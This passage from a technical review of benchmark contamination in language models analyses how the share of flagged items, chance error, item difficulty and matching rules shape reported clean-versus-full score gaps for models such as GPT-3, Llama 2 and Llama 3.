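| PaLM (largest) | 2022 | 20% to 85% | −5.8 to 3.5 | – |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 0.6% to 25% on six benchmarks | Unclear | – |
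| Llama 2 (largest) | 2023 | 15% to 26% on affected tests | 0.9 to 3.1 on affected tests | HellaSwag and MMLU humanities inflated |
| Llama 3 (largest) | 2024 | 0% to 99% | −0.2 to 41.0 | Large effect on some tests, none on others |
| HRM-Text (larger) | 2026 | 38% on DROP | 1.2 on DROP | Scores unlikely to depend on exposure |

### The same benchmarks in different reports

The figures for HellaSwag vary widely. The GPT-3 paper flagged only 1.5% of the items, and the gap between the full and clean scores was 0.1 points. The GLaM paper flagged 20%. The FLAN paper flagged 34%, with a gap of −0.2 points, though FLAN's HellaSwag score in the overlap analysis is far below its main result. The gap was two or three points for Llama 2 and more than 14 for Llama 3. The training data grew over these years, but the matching rules changed too, so the increase doesn't show that contamination got worse.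 GPT-3 already did much better on the flagged items (86.2%) than on the clean ones (79.2%), but there were too few flagged items to change the full score much.

The way HellaSwag and PIQA are often scored may explain why they stand out. In both, a model chooses the best continuation or solution from a few short texts. Researchers often compare the probabilities the model assigns to these texts, as Singh and colleagues did, instead of having it name a letter. Training on a passage makes its wording more probable, so a model that has seen the original text may favor the right ending even if it couldn't recite it. The FLAN researchers gave a similar explanation for PIQA and ReCoRD, saying that having seen the complete sentence is more likely to help in a test of this kind. In a reading test, the model gets the passage anyway, so having seen it before helps much less.

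This makes DROP's appearance among the exceptions harder to explain, and its gap also varies the most between models. It was 7.0 points for GPT-3, −10.6 for FLAN and 1.2 for the larger HRM-Text model. The first two figures come from clean splits of only 638 and 61 items, because DROP's long passages nearly always contain at least one 13-word match. The more lenient rule used for HRM-Text left thousands of clean items, so the 1.2-point gap is a much more precise measurement, although of a different model with different training data.

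## How the share of flagged items limits the difference

When a rule flags few items, even a large difference between flagged and clean scores barely changes the average score, as GPT-3's HellaSwag result showed. A short formula gives the exact relationship.

### The gap as a product

The score on the full benchmark is an average of the flagged score and the clean score, weighted by the number of items in each group. If f is the flagged share, then

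full score = f × flagged score + (1 − f) × clean score

Subtracting the clean score from both sides gives

gap = f × (flagged score − clean score)

The difference in brackets is the model's advantage on the flagged items. In the earlier example of 100 problems, ten of which had leaked, the model got all the leaked problems right and 60% of the others. Its advantage is 40 points, and the gap is 10% of that, or four points.

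In three of GPT-3's tests, using figures from Brown and colleagues, the gap between full and clean scores is only loosely related to the model's advantage on flagged items. In Anagrams 1, the model has to unscramble a word.

| Test | Flagged items | f | Flagged score | Clean score | Advantage | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 152 of 10,042 | 1.5% | 86.2 | 79.2 | 7.0 | 0.1 |
| Anagrams 1 | 327 of 10,000 | 3.3% | 49.8 | 13.8 | 36.0 | 1.2 |
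| PIQA | 526 of 1,838 | 28.6% | 89.9 | 79.3 | 10.6 | 3.0 |

The advantage on the anagrams is more than three times the advantage on PIQA, but the gap is less than half as large.

The flagged share, f, also limits the size of the gap. The flagged score cannot exceed 100%, so the gap cannot exceed f × (100 − clean score), which is 0.3 points for GPT-3 on HellaSwag. The rule flagged fewer than 4% of the items on ten of the 42 tests. On nine of those ten, the gap would have stayed below 1.5 points even with a perfect score on every flagged item. Brown and colleagues argued that so many near-zero differences were unlikely to be a coincidence, but this argument is weaker because some of those differences had to be close to zero, whatever the model had memorized.

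The same arithmetic explains some of the zero gaps in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. At the threshold Meta chose for SQuAD, the flagged share was 0%, so the gap had to be zero. Meta also reports that lower thresholds flagged many more SQuAD items and still produced no gap, which is much better evidence that overlap had little effect on the scores.

The identity holds for any score averaged over items, including F1. It does not hold exactly for BLEU, which pools matching phrases across the whole test. For GPT-3's German-to-English translations, the identity predicts a gap of 1.6 points, but the published scores differ by 2.2.

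### Relative and absolute differences

Brown and colleagues published relative differences, which make the anagrams look worse than PIQA because 1.2 points is 8% of a score of 15.0, while 3.0 points is only 4% of 82.3. They suggested a relative cutoff of 1% as a possible sign of overfitting, which is 0.8 points for a model that scores 80% but only 0.15 points for one that scores 15%.

The absolute gap is easier to interpret because developers usually compare models in percentage points. If one model leads another by a single point, a gap of 1.2 points could affect their ranking, whether the scores are near 15% or near 80%. Calculating the advantage on the flagged items from the absolute or relative gap also requires the flagged share.

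### Inflated scores and memorized items

Model reports often conflate whether leaked items raised the published score with whether the model did better on the items it had seen. The gap estimates the effect on the published score if the rule found all the leaked items and they are about as hard as the rest. Whether the model did better on seen items depends on the advantage, which can be large even when the gap is small.

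*IronLLM*, for example, concludes that contamination had limited impact, but this conclusion is about the published scores. For most benchmarks, it gives 2.5 points as the limit of the gap between the full and clean scores. A gap of that size means that the model scored five points higher on flagged items than on clean ones if half of the items are flagged, but 50 points higher if only 5% are.

A small flagged share is sometimes enough to rule out inflation. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares models trained on filtered text with models trained on randomly selected text. In one corpus, a search for 13-word matches flagged 161 of 36,934 test items, or 0.4%. Removing those items changed the larger filtered-text model's lead over its random-text counterpart from 3.11 to 3.16 points. If every item counts equally, the flagged items could have added at most about 0.4 points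 to that lead, and only if the filtered-text model had answered all of them correctly and the other model none. Copies that the search can find therefore do not explain the lead. But the comparison gives almost no information about whether either model had memorized the 161 items.

*Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) shows how a large advantage on flagged questions can make only a small difference to the overall score. The researchers trained four models on different mixtures of text and speech, then tested them on spoken multiple-choice questions. In one test, 23 of the 300 questions overlapped with the training data. One model scored 50.3% on the full test and 48.0% on the clean split, a gap of 2.3 points. These scores imply that it got 18 of the 23 flagged questions right, or 78%, which is 30 points above its score on the clean split.

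The researchers concluded that contamination did not have a major effect on performance. This is reasonable for the full scores but less convincing for the flagged questions, because 20 of the 23 matched Krist, a synthetic dataset that three of the models had trained on. Those three got 16, 17 and 18 of the flagged questions right, but only about half of the clean ones. The fourth model, which had trained on another synthetic dataset instead, did slightly worse on the flagged questions (61%) than on the clean ones (67%). If the flagged questions were simply easier, it should have done better on them too. This is the pattern one would expect from a leak, though with only 23 questions it could still be chance.

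When a larger share of items is flagged, any benefit from overlap makes a larger difference between the full and clean scores. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a logic test and part of the training data came from the same pool of problems, and 175 of the test's 450 items (38.9%) shared a 13-gram with the training data. Removing those items changed the scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points, depending on the model. The 22.2-point change implies a difference of about 57 points between that model's scores on flagged and clean items. The same 57-point difference would have changed the score by less than one point if the flagged share had been the one GPT-3's developers found for HellaSwag.

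The flagged share also accounts for much of the variation in the published gaps on HellaSwag. The table below covers the largest Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and includes both thresholds from *Llama 2*. It omits FLAN, whose HellaSwag scores in the overlap analysis are hard to interpret.

| Model | Flagged share | Advantage | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.5% | 7.0 | 0.1 |
| Llama 2, at least 80% of tokens matched | 8.4% | 10.6 | 0.9 |
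| Llama 2, at least 20% of tokens matched | 26.4% | 9.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3 | 85% | 16.8 | 14.3 |

From GPT-3 to Llama 3, the gap grew more than a hundredfold, while the flagged share grew by a factor of 56 and the advantage by a factor of only 2.4. The two Llama 2 rows are for the same model and the same matches, so one gap is almost three times the other only because the thresholds differ.

### How much of a gap could be chance

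Flagged and clean scores will differ somewhat even if a model gains nothing from having seen an item. The standard error is the typical size of such a chance difference. If σ is the standard deviation of the item scores, and is the same for both groups, the standard error of the advantage is σ × √(1/flagged items + 1/clean items). Multiplying this by f and simplifying gives

standard error of the gap = √f × σ / √(number of clean items)

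For answers that are either right or wrong, σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the full score. The factor √f appears because the clean split is part of the full benchmark. If a rule flags only 1% of the items, the two scores are based on almost the same items, so chance can make them differ only slightly.

Brown and colleagues published no standard errors, so the ones here are calculated from their counts and scores. For PIQA, σ is 38.2 points, and the standard error is √0.286 × 38.2/√1,312, or about 0.56 points. The 3.0-point gap is more than five times as large. For HellaSwag, the standard error is only about 0.05 points, so even a 0.1-point gap is about two standard errors. Winograd's gap is only about one standard error.

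A difference of more than two standard errors occurs by chance about one time in 20, so 42 tests should produce about two such results even if there is no effect. HellaSwag's result is therefore weak evidence on its own. *MathConstruct* (2025) deals with the same problem in a comparison of original and reworded mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 4.0 points higher on the originals, with a margin of 3.6 points at two standard errors. That difference was no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction, which tightens the standard for significance in proportion to the number of comparisons, here 12, one for each model. For 42 tests, the correction would require a gap of about 3.2 standard errors. PIQA's gap easily exceeds that, but HellaSwag's falls short.

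A gap too large to be chance can still have a cause other than a leak. The gap on Anagrams 1 is about 18 standard errors, largely because the flagged anagrams were trivial.

Singh and colleagues divide the gap by σ/√(number of clean items), without the factor √f. *Llama 2* does the same. Omitting √f makes gaps look less significant than they are, especially when the flagged share is small. For PIQA, the gap comes out at about 2.8 standard errors instead of more than 5, and for HellaSwag at 0.3 instead of 2.

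For the largest model on HellaSwag, *Llama 2* reports a Z of 7.42 for the 848 most contaminated items and −2.27 for the remaining 9,194. Both describe the same split, so they should have the same magnitude, and with the correct standard error both are about 7.8. Meta counted a test as affected only if Z exceeded 2 in magnitude for all four of its groups, so understating Z could change the result. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions with 50 leaked copies, Meta's formula gave a Z of only −1.3. With √f included, the gap is almost six standard errors, so a leak of that size is easy to detect.

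Singh and colleagues also use their formula to choose thresholds, and the missing factor biases that choice toward larger flagged groups. If the advantage were the same at every threshold, their statistic would be highest with two-thirds of the items flagged, and the correct one with half. This may partly explain why they flagged more than half of the items, on average, in eight of their 13 benchmarks for the first Llama models.

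Comparing the usual confidence intervals of the two scores can also mislead. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives a formula for the 95% interval around a benchmark score. For GPT-3 on PIQA, this gives 82.3 ± 1.7 for the full benchmark and 79.3 ± 2.2 for the clean split. The intervals overlap, although the gap between the scores is more than five standard errors. Each interval describes how much one score would vary on a fresh set of questions, but the gap is between two scores that share 1,312 questions.

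Researchers can avoid these formulas by removing items at random. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* removed 23 randomly chosen questions from the 300-question test, recalculated the score, and repeated this 100 times. For the model with the 2.3-point gap, none of the 100 scores was as low as the score on the clean split. The gap is also large by the standard error formula, at 2.8 standard errors, though it would be only 0.8 without the √f factor.

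Random removal cannot reveal inflation if too few items are flagged. In another of the paper's tests, only four of 1,000 questions were flagged, and each of the four models got three of them right. Even if a model had answered all four correctly, the probability of that happening by chance would have been about 3.5%, which is above the paper's 1% threshold for significance. It was therefore almost guaranteed that the researchers would find no significant inflation on this test.

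### When too few clean items remain

Flagging harmless items does not, on average, shrink the gap, as long as they are as hard as the unflagged ones. Suppose the rule in the 100-problem example flags the ten leaked problems and ten harmless ones. The model gets 16 of these 20 right, or 80%, and still gets 60% of the clean problems right. Its advantage on the flagged problems falls from 40 points to 20, but the flagged share doubles, so the gap is still four points.

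The difference becomes less precise as more items are flagged. In this example, its standard error is 1.6 points with 10 problems flagged and 2.4 points with 20. As the flagged share approaches 100%, √f approaches 1, and the standard error depends almost entirely on the number of clean items left.

GPT-3's result on QuAC is an extreme case because only 38 items are clean. The standard error could be as large as eight points, close to the 9.8-point difference between the scores. The uncertainty may be even larger, because QuAC has several questions about each passage and the 38 items may come from only a few passages. For DROP, the standard error is at most 1.8 points, so the seven-point gap is nearly four standard errors.

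Meta had the same problem with QuAC for Llama 3. It flagged 99% of the items and estimated gaps of 2.4, 11.0 and 6.4 points for the small, medium and large models. With about 1% of the items left, differences of several points between models could easily be noise. Meta left out results for other tests when the clean or flagged group was too small or the estimates were erratic.

Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) report such erratic estimates in *Lost in Inference*. They studied five tests of natural language inference, in which a model usually has to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To see how scores develop during training, they trained two models with 8 and 70 billion parameters from scratch on two trillion tokens. They then used these models to check for contamination, scoring the test items by Llama 3's rule and calculating the gap at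 a range of thresholds.

Madaan and colleagues found practically no inflation on four of the tests. HANS, one of the four, had few or no matches, so its clean and full scores were bound to be close. The other three, MNLI, SNLI and αNLI, are more informative, because low thresholds flagged large parts of them and the scores still did not change. Madaan and colleagues suspect that the matches came from the items' opening sentences, which the tests' creators had taken from public datasets.

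On ANLI, almost every item contained at least one matching 8-gram. The estimated gap rose sharply at the lowest threshold, then fluctuated as higher thresholds moved items back into the clean split. Such swings are expected when a group is very small. If a clean split has 20 items, one more correct answer raises its score by five points. Madaan and colleagues attributed the jump to the small clean split and concluded that contamination had not driven the models' high scores on these tests. They were right to discard the estimate, but the effect on ANLI remains unmeasured at the lowest thresholds.

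## Checking whether flagged items were leaked and equally hard

A difference between flagged and clean scores measures the benefit of a leak only if the flagged items gave away answers and were otherwise about as hard as the clean ones. The model's advantage on the flagged items (their score minus the clean score) has two parts:

advantage = p × b + d

Here p is the share of flagged items that leaked in a form that helps the model, b is the average gain on those items, and d is the difference the model would have shown without any leak. d is positive if the flagged items are easier, which looks like inflation, and negative if they are harder, which hides inflation.

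The gap is the flagged share f times the advantage, or f × p × b + f × d. Flagging harmless items along with the leaks leaves the first term unchanged but can make the second larger in size. Take the earlier test of 100 problems, where ten leaked and the model gained 40 points on them. A rule that flags only those ten gives a gap of four points. Suppose a looser rule flags those ten and 40 others, and the 50 flagged problems are slightly harder than the rest, so the model would score six points lower on them without a leak. The gap is then 0.5 × (0.2 × 40 − 6), or one point.

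### Reading the matching documents

The most direct way to estimate p is to read the training documents that matched. GPT-3's developers did this for the tests with the largest shares of flagged items or the most suspicious differences. The advantages below follow from their published scores.

| Test | Flagged share | What the developers found | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 94% | Passages without the questions or answers | 1.5 |
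| DROP | 93% | Passages without the questions or answers | 7.5 |
| QuAC | 99% | Passages without the questions or answers | −9.8 |
| Symbol insertion | 86% | Spurious matches | −0.3 |
| Winograd | 60% | 132 of the test's problems, in another format | 4.0 |
| LAMBADA | 43% | Substantial genuine overlap | 0.9 |
| PIQA | 29% | Web pages that the test's writers had used | 10.6 |
| German to English | 25% | News text in one language only | 6.6 |
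| Anagrams 1 | 3% | Palindromes and trivial anagrams | 36.0 |

The largest advantages are not on the tests with the most genuine overlap. In the three reading tests, every match the developers inspected contained the source text but not the questions and answers. The model could have learned background knowledge from these documents but could not have memorized an answer, so p is close to zero. The differences on DROP and QuAC must then come almost entirely from d, or possibly from chance for QuAC, which has only 38 clean items.

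The German matches were mostly snippets about events in the news, and none paired a sentence with its translation. For French and Romanian, in both directions, GPT-3 scored 0.5 to 2 points lower on the flagged sentences than on the clean ones. If having read a story in English helped a model match the human translator's wording, it should have helped in those languages too.

Symbol insertion is an artificial task in which the model removes stray punctuation and spaces from a word. The overlap search ignored those characters, so it wrongly flagged most of the test.

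Winograd and LAMBADA are different because much of their overlap was genuine. Even so, the advantage on LAMBADA was 0.9 points, with a standard error of about one point. A benefit of more than about three points is therefore unlikely, unless the flagged passages were also harder. The developers pointed out that their fill-in-the-blank format prevents the simplest kind of memorization, in which the model continues a passage it has seen. But when they ran LAMBADA without the blanks, the advantage was a similar 1.3 points.

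Brown and colleagues concluded that either their filter flagged far too much or contamination has little effect. Judging by these inspections, over-flagging was the main reason scores changed so little on the reading tests, while LAMBADA had real overlap that made little difference.

### Questions found with and without their answers

Tens of thousands of items have too many matches to read by hand, but a program can at least check whether an answer appears next to its question. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* does this for six multiple-choice tests. The researchers searched Bing for each question together with its correct answer, then checked whether Common Crawl had indexed the matching pages. They counted an item as contaminated if its text was similar enough to a page, allowing for small insertions and changes in word form.

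Most of the overlapping questions appeared with their answers. For MMLU, the researchers found 24.3% of the questions with answers and another 4.8% without. For HellaSwag, the figures were 12.0% and 0.4%. A particular developer may not have trained on a page in the Common Crawl index, since developers filter the crawl heavily and often do not disclose what they kept.

The researchers say they tested more than 20 models, and they list scores on three English tests for 15. On ARC, a set of school science questions, 12 of the 15 did better on the flagged items than on the clean ones. Nine did so on HellaSwag, and only three on MMLU. When the researchers counted only the MMLU questions they had found together with their answers, nine of the 15 models did better on those than on the clean questions.

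The MMLU scores of ten Llama models show why the two kinds of overlap need separating. Four of the ten are below, with scores in percent:

| Model | Clean | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, 65 billion parameters | 63.6 | 48.5 | 65.3 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 43.1 | 34.3 | 45.8 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 56.5 | 46.2 | 54.4 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 68.8 | 56.7 | 71.6 |

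All ten models scored lower on the question-only items than on the clean ones, nine of them by about 9 to 15 points. On the items with answers, their scores were within three points of their scores on the clean items.

The flagged question-only items were probably harder from the start, because reading a question without its answer can hardly make a model 12 points worse at it. The mix of subjects doesn't explain all of this difference in difficulty, since the largest Llama 2 model did worse on question-only items in three of MMLU's four subject areas and better only in the humanities. Comparing the two kinds of flagged items therefore mixes the effect of the answer with a large difference in difficulty, so the higher scores on items with answers don't prove, as the researchers claim, that this kind of contamination can severely affect results.

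These harder items can also pull the full score below the clean score. The chat version of the largest Llama 2 model scored 63.2% on clean items, 63.9% on flagged items with answers and 50.0% on flagged items without them. The last group is only about 5% of the test, but it puts the full score 0.65 points below the clean score.

The HellaSwag figures are less reliable. The paper's scores have changed between versions, and the January 2024 version has two conflicting tables. In one, the largest Llama 2 model scored 7.3 points higher on items with answers than on clean items, and in the other it scored 1.5 points lower. Different groupings of the items can't fully explain the conflict, because the model's full-test score in the second table, 88.3%, is higher than its score on any group in the first.

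### Why flagged items may be easier or harder

GPT-3's anagram tests are the clearest case of easy items making a score look inflated by leakage. A typical flagged item was "kayak = kayak", where the scrambled word is the same as the answer. Removing such items left a harder test, so the clean score fell even though the model had probably memorized nothing.

GPT-3 scored lower on the clean split of PIQA. The test itself could not have leaked, because it came out after the developers had collected the training data and its answers were not public. But some of its writers had copied from web pages that were in the training data. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorize, showed a similar drop, so the developers suspected that the copied items were simply easier, though they could not prove it. The smaller model's drop is useful evidence because a benefit from memorization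 should usually grow with model size, but it is not decisive, since that model had trained on the same web pages and might have memorized some of them too.

Easy items may well appear online more often than hard ones. *Excess Separability* (2026), which proposes detecting contamination from a model's internal activations, suggests that easy items tend to be shorter and more formulaic. For example, one problem in the programming test MBPP is to write a function that checks whether all the numbers in a list are different. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, found a nearly identical function in a public collection of code, but its author had written it to check a property of a graph. Many programmers will write the same few lines for such a simple task without having seen the test.

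Flagged items can also be harder. Another of GPT-3's artificial tasks, Cycled Letters, gives the model a word whose letters have been rotated. GPT-3 solved 20.5% of the 73 flagged items and 38.7% of the clean ones. On RACE-m, a reading test taken from school English exams, it scored 53.0% on the flagged questions and 60.4% on the clean ones. That difference is about 2.5 standard errors, and a leak would not explain it. If some of the RACE-m questions had leaked and raised the model's score on the flagged set by seven points, the two scores would have been nearly equal, and the test would have looked unaffected.

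Brown and colleagues say in an appendix that a much better clean score could mean that their filter mostly flagged easier items. This seems to be a slip, since removing harder items raises the clean score.

### Could the two effects have canceled out?

GPT-3's developers thought this unlikely because so many of their gaps were close to zero. The advantages on flagged items are a better test of that argument than the gaps, because the gaps also depend on the share of items flagged.

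Excluding artificial tasks, 24 of GPT-3's tests have at least 100 flagged and 100 clean items. The flagged items' advantage averages 1.0 points, with a standard error of roughly 0.9, and is positive on 13 tests and negative on 11. If leaks had typically added five points to the flagged scores, the flagged items would have to be about four points harder on average, across translation, trivia, reading and common-sense tests from very different sources. We have no reason to expect that from the matching rule. The developers' argument therefore holds up well as a claim about the tests as a group.

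It is much weaker evidence about any single test. The 24 advantages range from −7.4 to 10.6 points, even though the developers' inspections suggest that most of the overlap didn't reveal answers. Differences in difficulty of several points must therefore be common, and on any one test such a difference could hide an equally large benefit from leaked answers. A developer who reports a near-zero gap on one important benchmark can't rely on GPT-3's other 41 results to rule out a hidden benefit.

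Opposite differences can cancel out within a test. In the humanities, the largest Llama 2 model scored 13.5 points higher on MMLU questions found with their answers than on clean questions, but in the group of miscellaneous subjects it scored 4.2 points lower. The overall difference was less than three points.

The developers' other argument, that small models showed similar shifts, is more useful for individual tests. If the flagged items were harder and memorization hid this in the largest model, the small models should have done clearly worse on those items, because they had memorized less. But the developers published clean scores only for the largest model, so readers cannot check this for each test.

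### Subtracting a reference model's difference

The same idea works better with a reference model that cannot have memorized the items, for example one trained before the benchmark was published. The reference model's difference is an estimate of d, and subtracting it leaves an estimate of the benefit from leaks:

corrected advantage = (flagged − clean) for the tested model − (flagged − clean) for the reference model

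Suppose a rule flags 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 items, and two invented models get these scores:

| Model | Flagged items | Clean items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 75% | 70% | 5 |
| Reference model | 50% | 60% | −10 |

The tested model scores 71% on the full benchmark, one point higher than on the clean items, a gap that would usually be reported as negligible. But the reference model scored ten points lower on the flagged items than on the clean ones, which suggests that the flagged items are harder. The corrected advantage is therefore 5 − (−10), or 15 points. Multiplying this by the flagged share of 20% gives an estimated three points of inflation in the full score. If the reference model had instead scored 65% on the flagged items and 60% on the clean ones, the corrected advantage would be zero, and the one-point gap would be due to easier items.

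The correction adds noise because it depends on four scores. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the standard error of the corrected advantage would be about 5.3 points here, compared with 3.6 for the tested model's difference alone. The actual standard error of the corrected advantage should be somewhat smaller, because models tend to get the same items wrong.

Riddell and colleagues used other models to run this kind of check on MBPP. StarCoderBase had trained on The Stack, a large collection of public code that contained matches for the solutions to 20.8% of the test's problems. Its largest version scored 41.6% on the full test and 33.8% without those problems. This 7.8-point gap is unusually large and implies a score of about 71% on the problems with matching solutions. The other two model families, Pythia and CodeGen-NL, had trained on the Pile, which contained matches for only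 3.6% of the solutions. They generally did worse on the problems with matches in The Stack than on the rest, so those problems do not appear to be easier.

Pythia and CodeGen-NL are much weaker at programming, so a difference in difficulty might be harder to see in their scores. But the largest Pythia model still had an advantage of about 22 points on the 18 problems whose solutions were in its own training data. The sample is small, though the result fits the explanation that each model does better on problems whose solutions it was trained on.

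The open-source report found 40.6% of the questions in C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, online with their answers. Yi 6B, which was trained on Chinese and English, scored 81.2% on these flagged questions and 67.2% on the clean ones, a difference of 14 points. Mistral 7B, which was trained mainly on English, scored 1.1 points lower on the flagged questions than on the clean ones. Using Mistral's scores to correct for difficulty increases Yi's difference to about 15 points. But Mistral is an imperfect reference, because the flagged questions might be easier only for models trained on a lot of Chinese.

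The same subtraction works when researchers compare two versions of each item instead of flagged and clean items. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models' scores on original test questions and on paraphrases of them. On HellaSwag, even clean models scored about 21 points higher on the original wording, because paraphrasing had made the items harder. The gap was no larger for models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. Without clean models as a reference, nearly every model would have seemed contaminated.

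Xiao and Cheng therefore took the difference for each deliberately contaminated model and subtracted the difference for its base model. Averaged over four benchmarks, the corrected difference was 18.7 points for models trained on the original test questions. It was −1.2 points for two models trained only on the benchmark's official training set, which is legitimate. The base model was a nearly ideal reference because it differed from the tested model only in the extra training.

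### When the correction fails

Developers rarely have a reference model that hasn't seen the flagged items. If the reference model has seen them too, subtracting its advantage on those items removes part of the effect developers want to measure. Riddell and colleagues found that many of the HumanEval problems with matches in The Stack also had matches in the Pile. Their scores imply that StarCoderBase, Pythia and CodeGen-NL had advantages of about 42, 46 and 52 points on the problems that each had seen. Using Pythia as the reference for StarCoderBase could therefore remove most of StarCoderBase's advantage, whether it came from leaked solutions or from easy problems.

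A difference in ability between the models also distorts the result. Suppose the flagged items are easier and nothing has leaked. A weak reference model scores 60% on the flagged items and 40% on the clean ones, while a strong model scores 95% and 90%. Subtracting the reference model's 20-point gap from the strong model's 5-point gap gives a corrected advantage of −15 points, because the strong model has little room to improve on easy items. An error of that size could hide a real benefit from leakage.

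Comparing log-odds instead of percentages reduces this problem. The log-odds of a score s are ln(s/(1 − s)). On this scale, the same difference in difficulty corresponds to fewer percentage points near 0% or 100%. In this example the difference is 0.81 for the weak model and 0.75 for the strong one, so the correction is close to zero, as it should be. This works only if harder items are harder for both models to about the same degree. It doesn't help when the reference model is guessing, because then its scores contain no information about difficulty.

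Old models that cannot have seen a benchmark are usually weak, so the two problems tend to occur together. Xiao and Cheng compared the training dates of 12 models with the release dates of 11 benchmarks and found that none of the models was old enough to serve as a clean reference for nine of the benchmarks. In a larger set of 69 models, the clean group was a handful of old, weak models. For GSM8K, the estimated effect of possible exposure was +1.724 in log-odds when every item counted equally but −0.777 when more precisely measured items counted more, so the estimate can't be used to judge whether exposure raised scores.

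The estimate was stable only for a benchmark released in the middle of the period, with models of similar ability released before and after it. It was +0.248, or about six percentage points for a model that would otherwise score 50%. Even this estimate uses release dates as a stand-in for exposure, and a newer model may never have trained on the benchmark.

*Excess Separability* proposes matching the items by difficulty instead of relying on one reference model. Researchers would give each item to a panel of models that either predate the benchmark or have training data known to be clean, and record the share that answer it correctly. They would then resample the two groups of items until both had the same mix of difficulty, and compare the tested model's scores again. The panel could include both strong and weak models, because it is only used to rank the items. But if every panel model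 fails an item, researchers cannot tell whether it is slightly or much too hard for those models. This could apply to most items on a new benchmark written to challenge the best models.

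## Checking what string matching missed

A reference model can correct for flagged items being easier or harder than the rest, but not for leaked items that the rule never flagged, which stay in the clean split. Singh and colleagues found much larger gaps using other rules and thresholds, and on that basis they claim that many model reports underestimated contamination.

### How missed copies shrink the gap

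Suppose a share c of a benchmark's items leaked and the model gains b points on them on average. A rule flags a share r of the leaked items and nothing else. If the leaked items are as hard as the rest, the leak inflates the full score by c × b, but the gap is only

gap = c × b × r(1 − c)/(1 − rc)

The table uses a test of 100 problems and the same model as before, which solves 60% of unseen problems and every leaked one. It assumes that the rule finds half of the leaked problems.

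| Leaked problems | Full score | Clean score | Real inflation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64.0 | 62.1 | 4 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 80.0 | 73.3 | 20 | 6.7 |
| 90 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 36 | 3.3 |

The gap captures almost half of the inflation in the first row but only 9% in the last, because missed copies make up most of the clean split there. An almost completely leaked test can therefore show a smaller gap than a half-leaked one.

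### Letting the scores choose the rule

Nobody has a list of the items that leaked into a large training corpus, so Singh and colleagues judged matching rules by their effect on scores. They reasoned that a useful rule flags items on which the model has an unfair advantage. They compared four rules: PaLM's, the token-counting version of it that Meta later used for Llama 3, Llama 2's, and their own longest-match.

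They applied the four rules to 13 benchmarks and seven base models: four sizes of Llama 1, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and three sizes of Pythia, from 1.4 to 12 billion. For each of the 91 model-benchmark pairs, they tried a range of thresholds and kept the one with the highest z-score, which is the gap divided by their estimate of its standard error. Picking the largest gap instead would have favored tiny clean splits, whose scores vary widely by chance.

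They also plotted the gap against the flagged share. At the left of such a plot, the threshold is so strict that nothing is flagged, so the gap is zero. Lowering the threshold flags the items with the next-highest overlap and extends the line to the right. The line rises if the model does better on the newly flagged items than on the remaining clean ones, stays level if it does equally well, and falls if it does worse.

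In the test with ten leaked problems, a good rule would flag those ten first, and the line would climb to four points at a flagged share of 10%. Suppose the next 20 problems flagged match only in stock phrases and are fairly hard, so the model solves eight of them. The clean split now has 46 correct answers out of 70, or 65.7%, which is above the full score of 64%, so the line falls to −1.7. A developer who looked only at this looser threshold would see no inflation. Singh and colleagues found choosing a threshold especially necessary for mathematics word problems, where stock phrases often match.

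They read a falling line as a sign of false positives. That is probably right in many cases, but false positives of average difficulty would leave the line level. A fall shows only that the model does worse on the newly flagged items, which could be hard problems that leaked but didn't help the model enough to offset their difficulty.

### Larger gaps than developers had reported

For the largest Llama 1 model, Singh and colleagues estimated gaps of about 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard, 18 on HumanEval, and 10 or more on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. Meta had found no inflation on BIG-Bench Hard or HumanEval for Llama 2, and at most about three points elsewhere. The Pythia models had smaller gaps of roughly 2 to 8 points.

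Three tests showed no significant effect for any model. On COPA, which asks for the cause or result of an event, and SIQA, which asks about social situations, the rules flagged up to about half of the items, but there was no meaningful gap in scores. On DM Contest, a set of programming contest problems, the rules flagged nothing.

Longest-match found significant gaps in 54 of the 91 pairs, while the other three rules found them in 33 to 37. The table compares it with PaLM's rule, the best of the other three. The z-scores are averages over the models with a significant gap. MATH is a set of competition problems.

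| Benchmark | Models affected, PaLM's rule | Average z | Models affected, longest-match | Average z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 7 | 9.2 | 7 | 12.1 |
| HellaSwag | 7 | 12.6 | 7 | 10.3 |
| MMLU | 3 | 2.6 | 7 | 7.3 |
| PIQA | 7 | 6.7 | 7 | 6.2 |
| TriviaQA | 6 | 4.5 | 7 | 4.9 |
| GSM8K | 0 | – | 4 | 3.4 |
| MATH | 0 | – | 3 | 3.0 |
| HumanEval | 5 | 2.3 | 7 | 2.6 |
| Natural Questions | 2 | 2.3 | 1 | 2.6 |
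| MBPP | 0 | – | 4 | 2.3 |

The minimum match length mattered a great deal. With PaLM's rule on PIQA, the largest Llama 1 model's gap never rose much above four points when a match needed ten or more tokens. When the minimum was eight tokens, the rule flagged many more items and the gap grew. Singh and colleagues saw the same pattern on most benchmarks and concluded that requiring longer matches misses items that affect the score.

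This fits GPT-3's three-point gap on PIQA rather well. Its developers required a match of eight words, usually ten or eleven tokens, and flagged nearly as large a share of the items as Singh and colleagues did at ten tokens. The models and training data differ, but GPT-3's rule may well have missed the same kind of item.

Singh and colleagues tested whether a run that occurs only once among more than a trillion tokens is too rare to matter. They ignored any run that occurred fewer than 5, 10, 20 or 100 times. The stricter minimums either changed nothing or put items with a measurable effect back into the clean split.

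### What the search for a gap adds to it

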